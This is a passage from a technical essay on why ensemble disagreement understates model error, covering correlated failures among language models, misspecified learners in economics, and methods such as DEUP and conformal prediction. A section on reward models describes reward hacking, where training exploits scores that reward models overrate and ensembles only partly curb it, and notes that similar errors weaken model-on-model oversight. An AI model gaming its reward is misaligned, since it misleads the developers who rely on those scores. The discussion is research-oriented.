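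Jiménez and colleagues conclude that such estimates are incomplete in principle, because a distribution over models can't include the distance between its average prediction and the true process. This is true of disagreement, which stays at 0.67 whether the truth is 10 or 14. But data can still expose the bias. A residual plot would show the flat line's error, and they recommend checking for bias on held-out data.

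They also advise users to treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds on reducible uncertainty. This advice suits their deep ensemble but isn't safe for every method. With 100 examples from the oscillating curve, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which simulates draws from the posterior, gave a variance of 2.13, although its average deviation from the true curve was 0.179.

### Would a more flexible model solve the problem?

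Replying to Kirchhof and colleagues in *JUCAL*, Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) accept that an ensemble of overly simple models counts its approximation error as noise. But they argue that this inconsistency "vanishes when sufficiently expressive models are chosen", since a large enough neural network can approximate practically any function.

The running example supports them on approximation error. If the learner adds an x² term, its reported noise variance falls to about 0.01. Fits to separate samples of 10,000 then differ by about 0.003 at x = 1. They are typically about that far from the truth too, so their disagreement now indicates the size of their error.

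But the approximation theorem only guarantees that suitable weights exist, and regularisation can keep training from finding them. In the earlier ridge regression with 100 observations, suppose the true slope and the standard deviation of the noise are both 1.

| Penalty λ | Average estimated slope | Standard deviation across samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 25 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

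A stronger penalty moves the estimates further from the truth and closer to each other. At λ = 100, the bias is ten times the spread. With 10,000 observations and λ = 25, the bias is a quarter of the spread, so the reply holds when data are plentiful relative to the penalty. But Jiménez and colleagues' networks, with four hidden layers of 100 units each, still missed the oscillations with 500 examples.

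Heiss and colleagues concede in the same paper that deep ensembles with too much regularisation usually overestimate aleatoric uncertainty and underestimate epistemic uncertainty. Their method, JUCAL, is meant to correct this for classifiers by fitting two constants to labelled held-out data. One makes every member's probabilities more or less extreme, and the other stretches or shrinks the differences between members. JUCAL lowered log loss by up to 15% on text-classification tasks compared with established calibration methods. Stretching helps when members differ slightly but should differ more, but it can't help when every member gives 99% to the same wrong class, because they don't differ at all.

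## How much error do real ensembles share?

Anyone who knows the right answers can measure how much error the members of an ensemble share, but the members' disagreement can't show it. Software engineers measured shared error decades ago. To guard against programming mistakes, they asked separate teams to write the same program and let the versions vote, which removes a mistake only if most of the versions don't make it.

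### Programs that fail on the same inputs

John Knight and Nancy Leveson published the best-known test of this idea in 1986. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program from one specification, and Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million test inputs. Two or more versions failed on 1,255 of the inputs, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced.

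Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published a formula in 1985 that explains why. Let θ(x) be the probability that a program from a randomly chosen team fails on input x. Two teams that work separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

probability that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

If two systems failed independently, the probability that both fail on a random input would be the square of their average failure probability. The actual probability is higher by the variance in failure probability across inputs. That variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so even systems built by teams that never communicate fail together more often than independence implies.

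Suppose two systems each fail on 1% of inputs, and all of these failures fall within the same 2% of inputs, where each system independently fails half the time. Both fail on a quarter of that subset, or 0.5% of all inputs. If their failures were independent across all inputs, both would fail on 0.01%, one fiftieth as often.

A user who watched only for disagreement would be even further off. If the systems answer yes or no, they disagree on 1% of inputs. A user who assumed independent errors would infer that each system fails on about 0.5% of inputs and that both fail on about 0.0025%, but the true rate of joint failure is 200 times higher.

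Eckhardt and Lee's formula applies to versions from the same development process. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller later extended it to different processes, where a covariance, which can be negative, replaces the variance. If the second system failed only on a different 2% of inputs, the two would never fail together.

Evidence on AI-written software suggests that such luck is rare. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reviews an experiment by Ron and colleagues in which majority voting among three AI-written versions cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another, by Nogueira and colleagues, combining models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their errors were independent. The gain depended much more on which models they combined than on the programming language or the prompts.

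### Language models that differ only in their seed

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured shared error in language models by splitting the members' average reducible loss into their disagreement and the loss that remains after pooling their predictions. They used three openly released families, Pythia, DataDecide and Delphi, in which several models of each size differ only in their seed, the number that fixes the random starting weights and the order of the data. DataDecide has two branches, trained on the text collections C4 and Dolma. They also trained small character-level models and paired models of similar size from two generations of Alibaba's Qwen. Across these and other groupings, they made 72 comparisons of public models, with up to 671 billion parameters per member. They tested the models on text from an August 2026 web crawl to limit overlap with the training data.

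Disagreement shrank slowly as the models grew, roughly in proportion to N^−γ, where N is the number of parameters and γ ranged from 0.08 to 0.20 across the families. Shared error also followed a power law but shrank faster, with exponents between 0.17 and 0.33, so disagreement made up a growing share of the reducible loss. In the Delphi family, ten times as many parameters cut disagreement by 37% and shared error by 53%.

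| Family | Parameters per member | Disagreement (nats per byte) | Disagreement as a share of reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14 million to 405 million | 0.047 to 0.030 | 8.1% to 11.7% |
| DataDecide, C4 | 7 million to 1.3 billion | 0.038 to 0.021 | 5.3% to 11.8% |
| DataDecide, Dolma | 191 million to 1.3 billion | 0.027 to 0.020 | 9.5% to 11.6% |
| Delphi | 447 million to 9.7 billion | 0.031 to 0.016 | 9.3% to 14.4% |

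A nat is the unit of log loss when the logarithms are natural. The figures are scaled up to estimate the result for an unlimited number of members. For the largest Delphi ensemble, which has three members, this scaling raises the share from 9.6% to 14.4%.

Even in the most favourable row, the ensemble's members share about 86% of the reducible loss. Treating disagreement as all of that ensemble's epistemic uncertainty would therefore underestimate it by a factor of about seven.

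Ravanbakhsh and colleagues link the slow decline of disagreement to tokens that are hard to predict. As the Pythia models grew, disagreement about easy tokens fell quickly, while disagreement about hard ones persisted and made up a growing share of the total. The researchers don't know why the decline follows a power law.

### The loss that no model can remove

Nobody knows the irreducible loss, or floor, for web text. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated it by fitting power laws with a single shared floor to 28 ensembles from five families. The best fit was 0.317 nats per byte, with a plausible range from 0.260 to 0.334. The top of the range is the loss of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, the lowest of any model on the test text, because the floor can't be higher than a loss some model has reached.

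The floor has no effect on measured disagreement, but it changes the share considerably. The table above uses the top of the range, which gives the largest shares. Recalculating the Delphi figures with other floors gives less clear-cut results.

| Assumed floor (nats per byte) | Share at 447 million parameters | Share at 9.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6% | 3.6% |
| 0.200 | 6.6% | 6.6% |
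| 0.260 | 7.6% | 8.7% |
| 0.317 | 8.9% | 12.6% |
| 0.334 | 9.3% | 14.4% |

A lower floor adds the same amount of reducible loss at every size. This matters more for large models because they have less reducible loss. In the public families, the share would stop growing if the floor were between 0.14 and 0.20, depending on the family. Those values are below the plausible range, so the growth is probably real. But the range assumes that the power laws hold, and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues describe it as a sensitivity test, not a full confidence interval.

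If the public families are extrapolated to a trillion parameters, most of their error would still be shared. The best estimates of the unshared part run from 17% to 33%. The highest estimate at any floor in the range is 42%, for the Qwen pairs, whose members differ in more than their seed.

### Does uncertainty collapse in large models?

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, describes the shrinking disagreement as a collapse of epistemic uncertainty, and doubts that larger models always quantify uncertainty better. To explain the collapse, Kirsch proposes that a large network behaves like an average of many smaller ones, and these averages differ from each other less than the smaller networks do.

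The three members predicted 13, 14 and 15 when the truth was 10. Replacing each with the mean of 100 independent predictions with the same spread would reduce their disagreement from 0.67 to about 0.007. The ensemble would then look far more certain, but its squared error would still be 16.

*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* reaches a related conclusion for regression on randomly generated features, when there are too many features for the data to determine their weights. In this setting, the variance among ensemble members measures how much the prediction would be expected to change if the model had more capacity, which isn't uncertainty in any conventional sense.

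These results are compatible with a growing visible share. Kirsch's mechanism reduces disagreement without changing a fixed bias, so by itself it would make the visible share fall. In the language models, however, shared error fell faster than disagreement, so the visible share grew. The absolute amount of disagreement still collapsed, so a threshold such as "call a human if disagreement exceeds 0.03" would trigger less and less often as models grew, even though most of the error remained shared.

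Disagreement may still show where a model is weakest. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated the error in each context by comparing the models with a larger reference model. For the largest Qwen pair, disagreement explained 54% of the variance in this error on held-out text, while the entropy of a single model's prediction explained 10%. For Pythia, the figures were 35% and 27%. Entropy did better among the character-level models. The Qwen reference was also a Qwen model, so the comparison leaves out any error common to that family.

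### Members with a common past

Training several language models from scratch is expensive. A cheaper method trains one model part of the way and then branches, continuing it several times with the remaining data in different orders. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested this with their character-level models and compared the branches with fully independent runs. The loss of disagreement followed another power law:

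share of disagreement lost ≈ 0.857 × (share of training in common)^0.445.

Members that split after 10% of training lose about 31% of the disagreement, and members that split halfway lose about 63%. The loss rises steeply at first, so even a short shared history removes much of the disagreement. For a split at 90%, the formula gives a loss of 82%, but that is an extrapolation, since the latest branches split at 62.5%. The formula must also fail near the end of training, because members that share all their training are identical and lose all the disagreement, while the formula gives a loss of only 86%.

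Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) takes even less compute, because it freezes a trained model and trains only small matrices added to its weights. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained pairs of adapters from the 62.5% point, the pairs disagreed a quarter to a half as much as branches that continued training all their weights, and 82% to 91% less than independent runs. The adapters also used different optimiser settings, so the restriction to small matrices may not explain the whole difference. Other methods that explore only the neighbourhood of a single trained model, such as a Laplace approximation, may also miss much of the disagreement between independent runs.

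Rewarding the members for disagreeing, an obvious remedy, hardly improved the pooled prediction in branches trained this way. Disagreement rose to between 2.3 and 2.7 times its previous level, but the members' own errors grew by an amount equal to 93% to 106% of the added disagreement. The reward mostly created new errors for the members to disagree about and did little to expose the existing ones.

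### Reward models

Shared history matters in practice for reward models, which score a language model's outputs by how much people are expected to like them. Developers train the language model to raise this score, which can favour outputs that the reward model overrates. This problem is called reward hacking.

An ensemble gives some protection if the developer uses a cautious summary of the scores, such as the lowest. Suppose an output deserves a 2. If three reward models score it 9, 3 and 2, the lowest score is right. But if all three overrate it, with scores of 9, 9 and 8, the lowest is 8 and training still favours a bad output.

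*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that reward models share some errors but not others. Training a language model against one reward model did not improve its score from another trained on the same data, so the two reward models disagreed about the resulting outputs. Ensembles reduced this reward hacking. Those whose members were pretrained separately generalised better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows, and both did better than a single reward model. We would expect this order from the branching law, because members that differ only in fine-tuning share all of their pretraining. Some reward hacking remained even with the best ensembles, because all their members made similar errors.

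Later researchers have mostly tried to make such ensembles use less computation or to make their members more varied. *UMM-RM* (2025), which proposes its own reward model, summarises several attempts. One used a single shared network with several output layers. Another compared ensembles of output layers with LoRA ensembles and found the latter more effective against reward hacking, which again fits the pattern that ensembles protect better when their members have less in common. A third averaged the parameters of reward models trained under different conditions, which produced a model that was more reliable on unfamiliar inputs. But because averaging leaves only one model, there is no disagreement to serve as a warning.

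### Models from different developers

Models from different companies are trained separately and often have different architectures, so they might share much less error. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* by measuring how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong.

| Source of answers | Models | Average agreement when both are wrong | Agreement from random wrong answers |
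|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |

Random choice understates how often independent models would give the same wrong answer, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. If two independent models chose among three wrong options with probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%, they would agree 44% of the time. But a user who relies on disagreement to detect errors will miss a shared error whether it comes from a plausible wrong answer or from a flaw common to the models' training data.

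Models from the same company agreed on their errors more often, by about 7 percentage points in the larger dataset and 2 in the smaller. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and, where known, architecture.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Two models that are each right 90% of the time and err independently will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions, so raw agreement makes accurate models look alike. Their measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance, counts different wrong answers as disagreement, and uses the probabilities the models assign to answers. They compared each of 130 models only with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and found that similarity rose with accuracy. Question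 difficulty explained little of the trend, and its cause is still unclear.

More accurate models can make more similar errors without failing together more often, because they make fewer errors overall. But comparing their answers catches a smaller proportion of those errors. Similar errors also affect how models grade other models. Goel and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B judge free-form answers without an answer key. It marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the same questions (51% to 41%).

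Studies from 2026 give mixed evidence on how much choosing models carefully can help. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared four pairs of models on difficult science questions. When at least one model in a pair was wrong, both gave the same wrong answer 46.5% of the time for one pair and 2.1% for another. (These percentages aren't comparable with those from Kim and colleagues, who counted only cases where both models were wrong.) Low overlap is therefore possible, but who developed the models is a poor predictor of it. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model and a Qwen model had more similar errors than any other pair of different models, including two Qwen models of different sizes.

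In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. At the average of 0.77, pooling three equally variable forecasts would remove only about 15% of the error variance. Some of this correlation comes from chance events, not from shared ignorance. Two forecasters who both correctly give heads a 50% chance make the same error whichever way the coin lands. The paper cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, who face the same kind of randomness, so chance probably doesn't fully explain the models' higher correlations.

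### When every model is wrong

Pairwise correlations also can't determine how often all the models in a group are wrong at once, as *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves. Suppose three models each fail on half of all inputs, and every pair fails together on a quarter, as independence would predict. All three might fail together on a quarter of inputs, or never. The rate at which all the models fail together limits the accuracy of any method that picks one of their answers, including a majority vote.

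Chen measured shared error in 67 models from 21 providers. All of them missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlation between every pair of models predicted 2.3%, less than half the observed rate. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be from 3.0% to 8.1%, and a faulty answer key for a few of them would inflate the measured rate. But Chen also found more shared misses than predicted on harder mathematics problems. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) reports that the same kind of statistical model describes real errors well. It may do so for a typical group of models and still fail on the rare questions that every model gets wrong.

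Multiple-choice tests can hide such questions, because at least one model in a large group is likely to guess correctly. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that for 98.4% of questions, at least one of 15 models was right, and treats this as a sign that the models collectively know the answers. But if the questions had four options, at least one of 15 random guessers would be right 98.7% of the time. The paper's other results are more informative. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and a majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When Chen asked a set of science questions without options, all the models failed the same 12.7% of them.

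*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that 37 models all missed the same 160 of the more than 12,000 questions in the MMLU-Pro test. That count alone is weak evidence of shared error, because 37 random guessers would all miss about 2% of ten-option questions, which is more than 160. The better evidence is that at least 36 of the models chose the same wrong option on seven of those questions.

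### A case where disagreement exposes the error

In simulation-based inference, disagreement among an ensemble's networks can reveal a wrong model. Scientists use this method when they can simulate data for any parameter value but can't calculate the likelihood. They train a neural network to turn a dataset into a posterior, using simulated datasets that are each paired with the parameter that produced them. If the simulator is wrong, the real data may be unlike any in the training set.

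Alvey, Contaldi and Pieroni (2025), in *Simulation-based inference with deep ensembles*, trained five networks on a simple simulator to infer the shared mean of the ten measurements in each dataset, with a noise level of 0.01. On data like those in training, the largest KL divergence between any two networks' posteriors was about 0.07, which corresponds to a shift of 0.37 posterior standard deviations.

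They then added a bump, which the simulator never produces, to the middle measurements. The networks' posteriors began to diverge once the bump was higher than about 0.013, little more than the noise in one measurement, and diverged further as it grew. This disagreement has to be compared with the earlier figure of 0.07 because training alone causes some disagreement.

The networks diverge on unfamiliar data because training hasn't determined what they do there. Monte Carlo dropout's predictions spread out far from the carbon dioxide measurements for the same reason. Disagreement responds more to unfamiliar data than to error itself, but unfamiliarity and error coincide when a model's error pushes the real data outside its training range. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that language models could also disagree several times more on specialised material, such as chess games, chemical formulas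 and formal proofs, than on ordinary web text.

An error doesn't make the networks disagree more if the data still resemble the training data. Suppose the instrument adds 0.1 to all ten measurements. The dataset then looks exactly like one the simulator would produce for a mean 0.1 higher. If that mean is still within the range used in training, the networks agree as closely as usual, but their answer is wrong by about 32 posterior standard deviations. Alvey and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also note that a chi-squared test, which checks whether the measurements scatter around a flat line by more than the noise allows, detects the bump about as well and takes less computation. That test wouldn't detect the added 0.1 either.

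## When does a learner give up a wrong model?

In most of the examples so far, the learner had no influence over its data. A learner that acts on its predictions chooses part of its data, and a wrong model can lead it to take actions whose results happen to fit the model. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, often with the example of a firm that estimates demand and uses the estimate to set its price.

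### A price that confirms itself

Suppose a seller with no costs makes q = 10 − p sales a day at price p, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. The seller wrongly believes that each unit added to the price loses two sales, so it learns only the intercept a in q = a − 2p. Each day it estimates a as the average of q + 2p so far and charges a/4, the price that maximises p(a − 2p).

Without noise, if the first price is 5, the seller makes 5 sales, estimates a at 15 and cuts the price to 3.75. It expects 7.5 sales and makes 6.25, so it lowers its estimate and cuts the price again. The price settles at 3.33 and the estimate at 13.33. At that price the model predicts 6.67 sales, which is what the seller observes.

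The seller's profit is 22.2 at a price of 3.33, but would be 25 at a price of 5. The model predicts only 3.33 sales at a price of 5, for a profit of 16.7, so the seller sees no reason to try that price again. The first day's sales contradict this prediction, but one noisy day has little weight against hundreds of days at a price of 3.33. Sales at a second price would reveal the error, but no test on data from one price can, because a demand curve of any slope can pass through the same point.

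Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo defined this kind of outcome in 2016 as a Berk-Nash equilibrium. An action is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if it is the best choice under some belief that gives weight only to the parameter values that best fit the data the action generates, as measured by KL divergence. The learner still converges to a pseudo-true value, but that value now depends on what the learner does. At a price of p, the seller's best-fitting intercept is 10 + p. The seller's best price is a quarter of that intercept, so the equilibrium price solves p = (10 + p)/4, which gives about 3.33.

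Esponda and Pouzo showed that, under some conditions, behaviour that settles down must settle at such an equilibrium, though it may never settle. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) shows that the learner's beliefs eventually depend on how often it has taken each action. For instance, the seller's estimate is 10 plus the average of its past prices.

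In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, the model only has to fit the data as well as it can. The equilibrium is self-confirming if the model perfectly predicts the results of the chosen actions. The seller's equilibrium is self-confirming, which makes the seller's model hard to dislodge.

### A learner with a rival model

The seller never considers another slope. Ba (2021), in *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*, studies a learner that does have an alternative. It uses one model at a time to choose its actions, and keeps track of how well a rival would have explained the same data. The comparison uses the Bayes factor:

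Bayes factor = (likelihood of the data under the rival) / (likelihood under the current model).

Each likelihood is an average over the model's parameter values, weighted by their prior probabilities. The learner switches when the Bayes factor exceeds a threshold α > 1 and switches back if it falls below 1/α. Ba cites the statisticians Kass and Raftery, who recommend treating a Bayes factor of 20 as strong evidence. A model persists if there is a positive probability that, from some point on, the learner always uses it.

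Ba's main example is an artist who chooses an effort of 0, 1 or 2. Sales revenue is (effort + talent) × demand, plus noise, and effort e costs e(e + 0.5). The artist's talent is 1 and demand is 2, so the best effort is 1. The artist is wrong about their talent and learns only about demand.

An artist who believes their talent is 0 attributes unexpectedly high sales to strong demand. At an effort of 1, sales of 4 imply a demand of 4, so the artist raises their effort to 2. Sales of 6 then imply a demand of 3, so the artist returns to an effort of 1. The artist keeps alternating, and under their model no single value of demand fits both results. A correctly specified rival model fits both, so the Bayes factor in its favor eventually passes any threshold.

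An artist who believes their talent is 2 is disappointed by sales, blames weak demand and works less. At zero effort, the artist sees sales of 2 and infers that demand is 1, which makes zero effort seem best. The artist now earns 2 instead of 2.5, but the model fits perfectly, so the artist may never switch to the rival model, even if the rival is true. Overconfidence can therefore last, while underconfidence corrects itself. An earlier version of the paper, *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (2021), gives a similar result for investors. Extreme pessimists stay out of the stock market and see nothing to change their minds, but extreme optimists trade and learn.

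### Which wrong models persist

Ba's general results depend on which rivals the learner considers.

| Rivals | What the current model needs | Condition on its prior |
|---|---|---|
| Any model, with any prior | A self-confirming equilibrium that the learner has a chance of settling in | Probability of at least 1/α on the parameter values that support such equilibria |
| Any similar model, with a similar prior | The same | None |
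| Similar models from one restricted family | Roughly, a Berk-Nash equilibrium at which no similar model in the family fits better | None |

A model needs the same kind of equilibrium to survive small changes as to survive a completely different theory, because one small change is to mix 1% of the truth into every prediction. Unless the current predictions are already perfect for the actions taken, the mixture fits slightly better, and with unlimited data a slight advantage passes any threshold. Restricting the family can rule out that mixture, which is why models that fit imperfectly can survive in the last row.

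The seller example illustrates the condition on the prior. Ba assumes finite lists of actions and parameter values, so suppose the seller's include a price of 3.33 and an intercept of 13.33. At that price, the seller's model with this intercept and the true curve both predict 6.67 sales. If the intercept has a prior probability of 10%, the likelihood under the seller's model is at least a tenth of the likelihood under the true curve while the price stays at 3.33. The Bayes factor in favour of the truth therefore can't exceed 10, and a seller with a threshold of 20 keeps the wrong model. If the prior probability were 1%, the Bayes factor would approach 100 and the seller would switch.

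That switch would not be evidence about the slope, however. A rival with the same wrong slope and an intercept fixed at 13.33 would win by the same margin, because the Bayes factor favors a model that made a specific, correct prediction in advance. This also means a learner can keep a simple wrong model over a more complicated correct one.

A wrong model can even replace a correct one. *Online Appendix for “Robust Misspecified Models”* (Ba, 2025) gives an example in which a reader chooses between news outlets when the true state of politics is moderate. The reader starts with a correct model but is almost certain that the state is at one extreme, and so picks the outlet that leans that way. The outlet supports that extreme less often than the correct model predicts for an extreme state. A rival model allows only the two extremes and doesn't fully account for the outlet's slant, but together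 these errors make its predictions match the reports exactly. The probability that the reader switches permanently to the wrong model approaches 1 as the reader's initial belief approaches certainty.

Scoring each model by its best-fitting parameter value would remove the influence of the prior, but Ba shows that a flexible enough rival could then fit the noise and would eventually pass any threshold, even against a correct model.

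### When both models can be right

Ba's condition on the prior can't hold if a parameter can take any value in a range, because each exact value then has zero prior probability. Jin (2026), in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, analyzes this case when both models are correctly specified and the learner's actions don't affect the data.

After t observations, a model's remaining support comes from parameter values whose KL divergence from the truth is at most about 1/t. The volume these values occupy shrinks roughly as t^−λ, where λ is the learning coefficient. In ordinary cases, λ is half the number of conditions that the parameters must satisfy exactly. Of two competing models, the learner keeps the one with the smaller coefficient, whatever their priors and whichever one it started with.

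Jin's example is a worker trying to explain a stalled career. One model attributes it to zero ability, regardless of circumstances, which fixes only one quantity. The other attributes it to circumstances that cancel out the worker's ability, which requires both quantities to take particular values. Both models fit the data perfectly, but their coefficients are 1/2 and 1, so the Bayes factor in favour of the first grows roughly as the square root of the number of observations. The first model is favoured because more of its parameter values come close to fitting, not because the data show that it is true.

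Jin also notes that a misspecified model never persists against a correct one in this setting, because the log Bayes factor grows in proportion to the amount of data. This is consistent with Ba's result, in which wrong models survive because the learner's actions keep it from seeing the data that would show they are wrong.

A seller that charges only 3.33 is effectively in Jin's setting, since its wrong model can reproduce the sales at that price. Suppose the rival model learns both the intercept and the slope, so it includes the true curve. At a single price, the rival also only has to match average sales of 6.67. Both models therefore have a coefficient of 1/2, and Jin's result can't be used to choose between them. The Bayes factor settles at the ratio of the two models' prior densities for average sales of 6.67. If the rival's density is twice as high, the Bayes factor stays near 2, far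 below a threshold of 20.

### Ignoring the evidence

A learner can also keep a wrong model by overlooking the data that contradict it. Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2023), in *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors*, start from the idea that people neglect information that is irrelevant under their mistaken model.

Suppose a supplier makes the seller alternate between prices of 2 and 6. Sales are 8 at the lower price and 4 at the higher price, so q + 2p alternates between 12 and 16. Under the seller's model, the average of these figures contains all the information in the data about the intercept. A seller that trusts the model can therefore record only the average, 14, and discard the daily figures, but this also discards the evidence against its slope. With an intercept of 14, the model predicts sales of 10 at the lower price and 2 at the higher price, and is wrong by 2 every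 time.

Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues distinguish errors that persist under this kind of neglect from errors that people discover incidentally, because the data they consider relevant contradict the model. If the seller had to order stock separately for each day, it would need to compare sales with predictions at each price, and would soon find that it had two units too many or too few.

### Caution without a rival

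Instead of looking for a better model, a learner can become more cautious when its models fit badly. Lanzani, in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, studies a learner that evaluates each action under distributions that differ from its model's prediction. For a model that predicts distribution f, the value of an action is

the minimum over g of [expected payoff under g + KL(g‖f)/λ].

The learner averages this value over its beliefs about which model fits best. Here λ measures the learner's concern about misspecification and is unrelated to Jin's coefficient. When λ is close to zero, the penalty is so large that the learner trusts its models. With a larger λ, the learner prepares for worse outcomes than its models predict. Lanzani calculates λ from the data as the average log-likelihood gap between the learner's models and a much broader set of distributions, divided by a constant c.

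In one of Lanzani's examples, a taxpayer chooses an income of 1 or 2. The average tax rate is 25% on the lower income and 50% on the higher, which also takes effort that reduces the payoff by 0.4. The lower income is better, with an expected payoff of 0.75 against 0.60. But the taxpayer believes that the same rate applies to both. At an income of 2, they estimate a rate of 50%, conclude that an income of 1 would yield only 0.50, and keep choosing 2.

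The tax rate also varies randomly, with a variance of 1, but the taxpayer assumes a variance of 2, which gives a KL divergence of about 0.097. With c = 0.5, λ is about 0.19. Caution then lowers the value of the higher income from 0.60 to −0.17 and that of the lower income from 0.50 to 0.31, because a higher income is more exposed to changes in the rate. The taxpayer moves to the lower income and stays there. With c = 1, the taxpayer is cautious enough to leave the higher income but not cautious enough to stay at the lower one, so they never settle. Lanzani finds that such cycles arise naturally and uses them to interpret swings in monetary policy.

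The remedy worked in this example because the taxpayer was also wrong about the variance of the tax bill, which is an unrelated mistake. At any one income, their model predicts the average bill perfectly, so a taxpayer who knew the variance would see no misfit, lose their concern and return to the higher income. The seller at 3.33 is in the same position if it knows how noisy its sales are. Under Lanzani's guarantee, a learner with a suitable c gets a long-run average payoff at least about as high as the best payoff it could secure against every possible outcome, but it may stay in a self-confirming equilibrium. Caution can also make some biases worse, such as a failure to notice that two quantities are correlated.

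### What a rival adds

A learner can use a rival model to choose what to test. After a long time at a price of 3.33, a seller that also considers the true curve can work out that at a price of 5, one model predicts 3.33 sales and the other predicts 5. Each day at that price would typically multiply the Bayes factor in favour of the true curve by about 4, so three days would usually be enough to pass a threshold of 20. Ba's learner doesn't run such experiments, because it always takes the best action under its current model.

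The result of the experiment also depends on the rival model. Suppose the seller's only alternative is a slope of 3, with an intercept that fits sales at a price of 3.33. This rival predicts 1.67 sales at a price of 5. Actual sales are about 5, which is far from both predictions but closer to the seller's own. Each day would typically multiply the odds in favour of the wrong slope of 2 by about 65, so the same sales that would have made the seller abandon its model now make it more confident in it.

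The Bayes factor can therefore reveal an error only when the model is compared with a rival that predicts better. Here a specification test can reveal the error whatever alternative the seller considers. After three days at a price of 5, average sales would typically be about 2.9 standard errors above the seller's prediction, which is enough to reject the slope of 2.

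## What outside information lets a learner measure its own error?

Sales at a price of 5 exposed the error in the seller's model because the seller had not used them to fit it. Any learner with outcomes it didn't use for fitting can look for its errors in the same way. The conclusions it can draw depend on how it uses those outcomes and on whether they resemble the cases that matter.

### Predicting the error

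Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, train a second model to predict the errors of the first. They define epistemic uncertainty at an input x as the excess risk, which is the first model's expected loss at x minus the lowest expected loss that any predictor could achieve there. Under squared loss, the excess risk is

(model's prediction − true mean)².

This definition includes bias as well as variance, so an ensemble whose members all make the same large mistake has a high excess risk.

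To estimate its own error, the learner computes its loss on each held-out observation, fits an error predictor to those losses, and subtracts an estimate of the noise from the predicted loss. For example, the flat line's squared errors near x = 1 average about 0.454. Subtracting the noise variance of 0.01 leaves 0.444. The square root of that is 0.667, which is the distance between the line and the curve at x = 1.

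Estimating the noise requires separate information. Lahlou and colleagues suggest using an instrument's known margin of error, or measuring several times at the same x and taking the variance of the results. If neither is possible, they use the whole predicted loss as a cautious estimate of the excess risk. At x = 1 this makes little difference, because the predicted loss of 0.454 is close to the excess risk of 0.444. Where the line crosses the curve, the estimate would be 0.01 although the excess risk is zero.

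The error predictor is a learner, so it can also be misspecified. If it could represent only straight lines, it would predict a loss of 0.099 everywhere, because the losses are symmetric around x = 0. With an added x² term, it would predict 0.226 at x = 1, half the true loss. More held-out data wouldn't correct either prediction. Lahlou and colleagues leave the theory of their method under misspecification to future work.

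The learner could instead use the held-out outcomes to improve its predictions, since the residuals near x = 1 average 0.667 and their sign gives the direction to move the line. A separate error predictor is more useful when the learner has to decide what to observe next. In that setting, the learner can score its prediction for each new observation before training on it, so it doesn't need to set any data aside. Lahlou and colleagues also give the error predictor extra inputs, such as an ensemble's disagreement and the density of the training data near x. The error predictor is trained on the observed losses to estimate how large an error a given amount of disagreement implies.

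One test used an image classifier trained on photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, with photographs of house numbers as unfamiliar inputs. Some of the classes were repeatedly left out during training to give the error predictor large errors to learn from. The predicted uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.43 with the actual loss, compared with 0.38 for a deep ensemble, though the two methods were equally good at telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones. Leaving out classes helps only if the resulting errors resemble those the classifier will make later. For the same reason, errors at held-out values of x between 0 and 0.2 would reveal almost nothing about the error at x = 1.

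### Coverage on average

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered in the 1990s, also uses held-out outcomes but comes with an exact guarantee. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple version. The learner fits its model to one part of the data and computes the absolute residuals on the rest. It then uses one of the larger residuals as the half-width of its prediction interval.

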